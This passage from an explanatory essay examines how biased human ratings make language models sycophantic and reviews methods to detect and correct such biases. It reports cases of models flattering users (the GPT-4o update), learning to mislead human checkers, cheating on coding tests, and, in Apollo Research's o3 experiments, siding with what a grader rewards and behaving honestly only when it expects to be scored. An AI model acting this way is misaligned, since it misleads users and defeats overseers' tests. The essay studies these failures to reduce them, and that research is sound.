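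Strong optimisation can also reduce the share of endorsing answers. Suppose that endorsing answers all have a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the remaining 5% are outstanding and have a reward of 2. The share of endorsing answers rises from 30% to 47% with β = 1, but falls to 5% with β = 5, because the outstanding corrections then make up most of the answers. This is a reason to make sure raters see some excellent corrections. If every correction they see is curt, their ratings give the reward model no basis for scoring any correction highly.

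### Tests of the theory

Shapira and colleagues checked two of these steps with publicly available models. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a language model write 128 replies to each. They instructed the model to support the user in half of the replies and to be accurate in the other half. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

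On 30–40% of the prompts, the supportive replies had a higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

The researchers then had a different model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and more accurate on the others. This pattern matches the theory. A model trained with RL was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

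These reward models favoured the accurate replies on most prompts, so the experiment doesn't suggest that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. The researchers also acknowledge a possible confound. A model told to be supportive may write in a warmer or more assertive style, and the experiment did not control for length or tone. Some prompts are questionable too. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false claim to correct.

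The theory describes a policy that reaches the exact optimum and can adjust its answers to each prompt separately. Real training stops earlier and changes one set of parameters used for every prompt. The formula would therefore not capture effects that spread from one kind of prompt to another. For example, a model that learns to agree with users who are right could also agree more with users who are wrong, even if no rater rewarded that.

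Sycophancy also has sources other than raters' comparisons. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 versions of small open models, from before post-training to release. Before post-training, every model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. At that stage the models rarely abandoned an answer after the user objected, but every later version did so more often.

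Some of those later versions had been trained on demonstrations but not yet on comparisons. Demonstrations of polite apology may therefore teach part of the habit before any rater chooses between two answers.

Giving a model information about the user can increase its sycophancy without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points.

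### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. Their formula for the penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. When rewards differ only by agreement, the penalty is 0.405, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. In the example with the double dose, it is 0.30 for β = 1 and 0.38 for β = 5, since the right correction depends on how hard training pushes.

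The researchers prove that, of all the policies that endorse false claims no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to the policy ordinary RL would have produced. The model therefore keeps as much as possible of what it would otherwise have learned. But the penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that endorsed a false claim 30% of the time before training would still do so afterwards.

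They did not test the penalty in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic, but that experiment did not compare the minimal penalty with a cruder one.

The main practical obstacle is that the developer has to know which claims are false and which answers endorse them. Agreement is difficult to detect when an answer leaves out an objection or accepts the user's framing. A policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. If a developer could reliably identify false claims in every field, raters' bias would matter much less. For specialist claims, an expert would probably have to judge which are false.

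### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Such feedback can miss later harm, since a patient may give a reassuring reply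 a thumbs-up long before bleeding starts.

A small change in the weights of two rewards can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward scores endorsing a false claim 1 point below correcting it, while the thumbs reward scores it 2 points above. Endorsing the claim then scores 0.4 points lower overall if the weights are 80% and 20%, but 0.2 points higher if they are 60% and 40%. A model that starts out endorsing the claim 30% of the time and trains with β = 5 ends at 5% with the first set of weights and at 54% with the second.

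The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers, who were experienced designers of model behaviour, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It gave no results from a version trained without the thumbs reward, so readers cannot tell from the explanation how much of the change came from that reward. The clicks also came from users judging answers to their own messages, whereas paid raters often judge answers to someone else's.

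Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, since someone who believes a false claim will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. The datasets in the Meta study loosely fit this conjecture. The gap was larger in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on conversations they started, and in HH-RLHF, where crowd workers chose as if the request were their own. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and Shapira and colleagues did not test their conjecture.

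### Length, formatting and a confident tone

The same arithmetic applies to any feature that raters favour for the wrong reason, including the familiar wording that makes a model's stories resemble one another. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) gives a small example involving presentation. Participants read notes on the same texts by a person and by an AI model, and on average agreed with 72.3% of each annotator's notes. Yet 43.9% preferred the AI and 23.4% the person, while the rest had no preference. The study attributes the difference to style and structure. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the split among participants who stated a preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.63, larger than the gap in the 60% example.

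Length and tone have similar effects. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that much of the increase in reward when models were trained on human preferences came from longer answers. That year, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that crowd workers noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text. A reward model trained on such judgements would score a confident tone as if it were accuracy.

Training can amplify a feature that raters don't care about if it tends to appear in better answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". RL raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%, although the labeller had no preference for it.

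Longer or better-formatted answers waste some of a reader's time, but persuasive wrong answers are more serious because they undermine raters' ability to judge. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. They had a model write 4,096 replies agreeing with each misconception, and used a reward model to pick the most convincing. They then used the reward model from Anthropic's training of Claude 2 to compare the selected replies with two kinds of correction.

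The preference model preferred the sycophantic reply to a plain correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually won, but they still lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Experts who write demonstrations should therefore explain their corrections, because an unexplained one is likely to lose to a fluent reply that agrees with the user.

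Selecting the best of many replies only approximates training. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on rewards meant to reflect human approval, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After training, people accepted the models' wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The models had become better at convincing people without becoming better at the tasks. A model can exploit persuasiveness across many different questions, just as it can exploit a fault in a verifier.

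### Does expertise protect against these biases?

Sharma et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. examined comparisons made by crowd workers and ordinary users. Experts should do better because they more often recognise false claims. To illustrate how much this could help, suppose that raters choose the answer endorsing a false claim 5% of the time when they recognise that the claim is false, and 60% of the time, as before, when they don't.

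A layperson who recognises 10% of false claims would choose the endorsing answer in 54.5% of comparisons, and a specialist who recognises 80% would do so in 16%. A rater who recognises more than about 18% of false claims will reward correction on average, even if they like agreement as much as anyone else.

However, specialists who recognise 80% of false claims overall may recognise nearly all the familiar ones and miss most of those at the edge of their field. The 60% preference for agreement remains for those claims, which are also where developers most need experts. Even a specialist who could recognise a false claim may not have time to check it, as probably happened in *DeepFact*.

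Experts can also share a user's false belief, and will then confidently prefer the reply that repeats it. Knowing a subject also gives them no special protection against being swayed by good formatting. A lawyer who can tell whether a clause is enforceable may still be more impressed by a memo with clear headings, sometimes with good reason.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid raters' biases by basing rewards on explicit rules or the judgement of other models. But rules can bring the bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, because judge models that applied them tended to favour sycophantic answers. They had a language model write two rubrics for each value, one that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric that emphasised social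 harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers used each rubric to train a copy of Llama 3.2 3B. After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.3 percentage points higher with the emphasised rubrics than with their opposites. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%). By then, inappropriate agreement was higher with the emphasised rubric for all 20 values, with a difference of 6 points for supportiveness.

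With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions, so the result shows that a rubric can introduce sycophancy, not that rubrics usually do. A doctor probably wouldn't reward a reply for leaving the patient's mistake about ibuprofen uncorrected. But they might well include "supports the patient's choices" in a general rubric for good bedside manner, and a judge model could apply that criterion to the ibuprofen question.

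### Inheriting a bias or pleasing the grader

In the explanation so far, the model agrees with users because agreement earned reward in training, and it needs no idea of who scores its answers. A model could also agree because it has worked out that its grader rewards agreement. That would be reward-seeking, which Apollo Research defines as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

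A reward-seeking model and a model with an inherited bias would behave the same for as long as the grader rewarded agreement. If they learned that the grader had begun to penalise flattery, the reward-seeking model would stop flattering users immediately, whereas the model with the inherited bias would continue until further training changed the habit.

Apollo Research's experiments with OpenAI's o3 rely on this difference. Besides the test in which the model could break a promise, the researchers tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style and users preferred the other, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies used the style the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

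The documents had to give two parties conflicting preferences because, in earlier attempts that described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's style in order to help users.

The researchers repeated this with four versions of o3 from the same RL run, testing each on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. When the documents set any two of those three against each other, the results changed much less over the run. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

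A second test of honesty, in which a model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave the same pattern as the broken promises. Apollo Research also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original.

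The experiments show that RL can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents described an automated code grader, so the experiments don't show that models trained on people's comparisons try to please those people.

This affects what better data can achieve. If a model has inherited a bias from its raters, less biased comparisons remove the reward for that bias, and further training can weaken it. A reward-seeking model might respond to the same comparisons by learning only that the grader's taste has changed. It would then correct the patient about ibuprofen whenever it expected to be scored, and the developer's tests for sycophancy would show an improvement. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would have to find out what the model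 says to the patient when it believes nobody is grading it.

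## Can a bias be found and removed after the data are collected?

A developer who suspects that its raters favour long or agreeable replies can rarely afford to collect every judgement again. It can instead try to estimate the bias from the existing judgements and correct for it in training. Whether this works depends partly on what the developer recorded when it collected the judgements.

### What the records must contain

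The record of a comparison includes at least the prompt, the two replies and the rater's choice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) observe in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that preference datasets often include timestamps as well. But the datasets don't reliably identify the rater, and they usually omit how long the rater had been working, what they had seen before and how the firm assigned tasks.

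A developer needs a code for each rater to tell whether one person or fifty people prefer long replies, and the time and order of the judgements to see whether the preference grew during a shift. It also needs to know which version of the instructions was in force. If a firm started asking for more detail in March, raters who chose longer replies from then on were just following instructions. The record should also show which reply the rater saw first, since order may influence the choice.

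Whether a bias can be found also depends on how the developer assigns tasks. If two groups of doctors never judge the same pair of replies, a difference between their choices could come from the doctors or from the replies. The developer can avoid this problem by giving both groups some of the same pairs, chosen at random.

### Tests for bias and drift

The most direct test uses pairs of replies that differ in one feature. For example, a doctor could compare the same advice about warfarin with and without bold headings. A doctor who picks the version with headings in 60 of 100 such pairs is probably biased towards headings. But 100 pairs are barely enough to distinguish this result from chance, because someone choosing at random would pick the headings between 40 and 60 times about 96% of the time.

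Length is harder to isolate because extra words usually add content. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems, whose solutions can be made longer without becoming wrong. Five reward models compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one that was either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words). A reward model that ignored length would pick the correct solution equally often in both cases. An older model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes chose the incorrect solution over the padded correct one. The reward models' accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

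Repeating items without telling the rater shows how consistent that rater is. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats. The first annotator gave the same label on 61 of the repeats and the second on 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which suggests inconsistency rather than drift. The second used "annoying" for 5.6% of the 2026 examples in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which was labelled on a different day. Because the items came in random order, this shift should have affected all kinds of example about equally.

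Measuring agreement between raters over time can reveal a decline that an overall figure does not show. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three native speakers of Setswana label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets, and logged the time of every label. Overall kappa was 0.76, which counts as excellent, but it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Working speed did not explain the fall. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three people labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches took more days, though, so fatigue or pressure at the end of term may partly explain the lower agreement on tweets labelled further apart.

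The researchers also looked for "autopilot", meaning long runs of the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches. But even an attentive rater would produce runs averaging about 1.6 if tweets with the dataset's final mix of labels came in random order, so a change in the tweets could explain some of the increase. Mixing a few early tweets into the later batches would have distinguished autopilot from a change in the tweets.

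### Tired or distressed raters

None of these comparisons between raters would catch a drift that affected everyone at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a framework for detecting such a drift. They use "rater state" to mean a person's emotions, attention and self-control while working, as opposed to lasting traits. They are mainly concerned with sustained strain, for instance in people who moderate violent content before they rank chatbot replies, or who rank replies to messages about self-harm. They suggest that such raters may start to prefer replies that immediately validate the user's feelings and postpone practical advice.

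Suppose that 20% of judgements come from people under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply. The overall preference for that reply then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, which creates a reward gap of ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. With an optimisation strength of β = 5, this gap raises the share of validating answers from 30% to 44%.

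Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group correlate at 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

A developer with full logs would look for preferences that change within a session as distressing prompts become more common, and for raters whose preferences change together when workloads or policies change. It would then check whether these changes remain after accounting for the topic, the model version and the instructions. Logs can be misleading, however, because they omit work done with the tracking software switched off. The television producer who worked this way for Mercor would seem less tired in its records than he was.

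Outsiders can examine only the finished models. For them, the framework includes a pilot study that would use 200 prompts and three versions of the open model Tülu 3 8B to measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. The pilot could test whether these measures work, but not whether strained raters caused the behaviour, because GPT-4o, not people, rated the new comparisons used in Tülu 3's preference training.

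All of this is still a proposal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no results from rater logs or from the pilot, and the numbers in their calculations are illustrative. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from ranking replies. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that assigns work based partly on annotators' mood and fatigue, but its tests used simulated annotators who tired on a programmed schedule.

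### Adjusting for bias during training

A developer who already suspects a particular feature can correct for it while training the policy. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, adapt DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. DPO treats (1/β) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward for answer y, leaving out a constant that cancels when two answers share a prompt. Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) adds a number for each rater and works as follows:

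1. The developer names a feature, such as length, and marks each reply in a pair 1 if it has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Each rater k gets a bias θₖ, which starts at zero.
3. The method predicts the rater's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula, but uses the gap d = r(A) − r(B) + θₖ × (A's mark − B's mark).
4. Training adjusts the policy and the biases together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.
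5. The developer keeps the policy and leaves the biases out of it.

For example, suppose a rater has a bias of 0.6 towards long replies and training hasn't yet changed the policy. Ordinary DPO gives each choice a weight of 0.5 in updating the policy. BA-DPO gives a choice a weight of 0.35 when the rater picks the longer reply and 0.65 when the rater picks the shorter one. If both replies have the same mark, the weight stays at 0.5.

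### A lean that all raters share

No amount of data lets the method separate a rater's bias towards longer answers from the true value of length. Suppose two raters seem to favour longer answers by 0.2 and 0.6 in log-odds. When two answers are otherwise equally good, the first rater picks the longer one 55% of the time and the second 65%. These percentages depend only on the sum of the rater's bias and the true value of length. They are therefore the same whether length is worth nothing and the biases are 0.2 and 0.6, or length is worth 0.2 and the biases are 0 and 0.4.

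| True value of length | First rater's bias | Second rater's bias | Long answers after training (from 50%, β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 88% |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 98% |

The comparisons establish that the raters differ by 0.4, which is true in every row, but they can't show whether both raters overvalue length or whether length deserves some of the credit. More comparisons would measure the 55% and 65% more precisely but wouldn't help choose between the rows, which lead to completely different policies. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to any number of raters, as long as overlapping pairs connect them all. Weighting raters by reliability doesn't help either, since raters who share a bias agree with one another and so look reliable.

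The comparisons alone cannot settle the question. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting policy, which corresponds to the row where length is worth 0. A model that was already too wordy therefore stays too wordy. The developer can instead set a target rate for the feature. Judgements from a few unbiased people would also settle the question, but the developer would first have to establish that they were unbiased, and Ferrara and colleagues leave this approach to future work.

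### How well the adjustment works

The first test used replies signed with invented names and 60 simulated raters, who on average favoured names typical of women and of Black Americans. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, ordinary DPO raised the share of women's names from 50% to 96%, and BA-DPO raised it to 55%. The share of names typical of Black Americans rose from 52% to 99% with DPO and to 61% with BA-DPO. In an 8-billion-parameter model, BA-DPO removed 93–95% of the shifts towards these names. The test favoured BA-DPO because the simulation generated the votes with the same formula that BA-DPO assumes.

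The second test used real raters' choices from the same dataset as the RGPO experiments. When one reply had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters chose the longer one 73% of the time. The table shows the average length of the trained models' answers in tokens.

| Training | 0.5B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for all raters | 341 | 344 |
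| BA-DPO, a bias for each rater | 335 | 347 |
| R-DPO, an earlier method with a length penalty | 311 | 317 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. Some of that length may have been useful, so the researchers also tested how well each policy's rewards predicted raters' choices. After DPO, the smaller model's predictions were 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, a sign that it had learned to prefer longer replies. After BA-DPO, the difference was 0–2 points. R-DPO removed more words, but the model began to favour short replies.

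An automatic judge scored the 8B model 6.1 after BA-DPO and 6.5 after DPO. The judge also ranked the methods in order of response length, so the lower score may not reflect a loss of quality. A clearer weakness is that BA-DPO corrects only the features that researchers declare. When they declared only one of two biased features in the name experiment, the other stayed in the policy.

### Subtracting the effect of length

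A developer can also correct a reward model that has already learned a bias. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the average reward for answers of each length and subtract it. Suppose answers of 1,000 characters average a reward of 2.0 and answers of 2,000 characters average 2.6. Before the correction, a long answer with a reward of 2.9 ranks above a short one with 2.5. Afterwards, the long answer has 0.3 and the short one 0.5, so the short one ranks higher.

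The correction needs no new judgements and takes seconds. Combined with a simple length penalty, it raised the scores of 33 reward models on a standard test by an average of 3.11 points. Huang and colleagues also used corrected rewards to choose the comparisons for DPO. Compared with uncorrected rewards, this raised length-adjusted win rates by about 9.5 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 7 points for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

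The method assumes that, on average, length is unrelated to true quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested it on five reward models in *Reward Bias Substitution* and found a further problem. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. On school mathematics, the correction left all five favouring longer answers. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so a near-zero correlation across prompts is weak evidence that the bias has been removed.

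Fein and colleagues instead found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates padded answers from concise ones, and removed it. This reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on a standard test. Sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles were harder to reduce, apparently because no single direction captures them.

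A correction can achieve its aim and still do harm elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for every token. Compared with no penalty, the strongest one shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Confidence probably rose because a model can shorten its answers by leaving out expressions of doubt.

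Length can also correlate with agreement. Among 14,375 replies to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it did not measurably do so in the GRPO experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction removed a bias, replaced it with another or lowered quality, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. To find out, the developer has to optimise against the corrected reward and examine the resulting answers, including features the correction wasn't meant to change. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out that it had replaced one bias with another. The penalty for agreement that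 Shapira and colleagues proposed would need the same check.

### Rewards built from named criteria

An ordinary reward model gives a score without reasons. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the reward as a weighted sum of named criteria that a developer can inspect. A language model turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty, and the experiments used 89 of them. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored and ranked answers, and a statistical fit to the rankings gave each criterion a weight.

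The weights revealed an otherwise hidden bias. Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the principles it was applying discourage sycophancy. A judge model scores sycophancy by comparing an answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. When the researchers made the weight strongly negative, all three trained models were much less influenced by whether users said they liked a text, though some influence remained. The reduction extended to kinds of text that were absent from training.

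The criteria can also keep a bias out of the reward. The researchers altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and also showed it in film recommendations, while those trained with the named criteria changed little. One criterion measures whether a model treats similar people differently, but not which gender benefits, so its weight can't make the reward favour the stereotype.

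There were side effects here too. Raising the weight on helpfulness made answers more harmful and moved some models towards liberal positions, and some trained models did worse than the originals on general tests. Gaebler and colleagues used a mild form of training, in which they picked the best answers from a fixed set and had the models copy them. Under RL, a model might exploit whatever the criteria leave out.

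Giving a reward model explicit features doesn't by itself make it less biased. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra inputs: length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt. The models' scores for predicting crowd workers' choices rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model that predicts raters better may also reproduce their biases more closely.

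### Deciding what counts as a bias

All these methods need someone to decide which preferences are mistakes. A reply that tells the patient on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen, explains the risk of bleeding and suggests paracetamol is longer and better than one that only says no. A correction that treats length as worthless would penalise the explanation. For a nurse who needs a dose in an emergency, though, extra explanation could be a fault.

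The same goes for agreement. If the patient writes, "I shouldn't take ibuprofen with warfarin, should I?", it is right to agree. Removing all of the raters' preference for agreement would remove sound judgement as well as bias.

Setting a target rate makes the choice visible, but the developer still has to choose the rate. An even split between men's and women's names is easy to defend, whereas nobody can name the correct length for all answers. Gaebler and colleagues could move their models from liberal to conservative positions by changing two weights, but their method doesn't determine where to stop. Ferrara and colleagues recommend involving the people affected when deciding which features to treat as bias.

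### Records about the raters

Bias estimates are also information about individual raters. A doctor recorded as favouring replies signed with white-sounding names could lose work, and a log of a rater's distress or fatigue is close to a health record. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating raters' identifiers and estimated biases as personal data.

Estimates of a rater's bias may be wrong as well as sensitive. In the real comparisons used to test BA-DPO, each rater judged an average of about 36 pairs in which only one reply had special formatting. If a rater chose the formatted reply in 73% of them, the estimated bias would be 1.0, but the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 1.7. That interval is too wide to justify dismissing the rater, who may also have chosen the formatted replies because they were better.

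A developer may not need these records to correct the policy. In BA-DPO's experiments, estimating a single bias shared by all raters worked about as well as estimating a separate one for each person, because the policy isn't given the rater's identity and can learn only the bias that raters share. Individual estimates are useful for auditing raters, and a developer who wants them could store coded identifiers, keep the key separate and delete the estimates when the audit ends.
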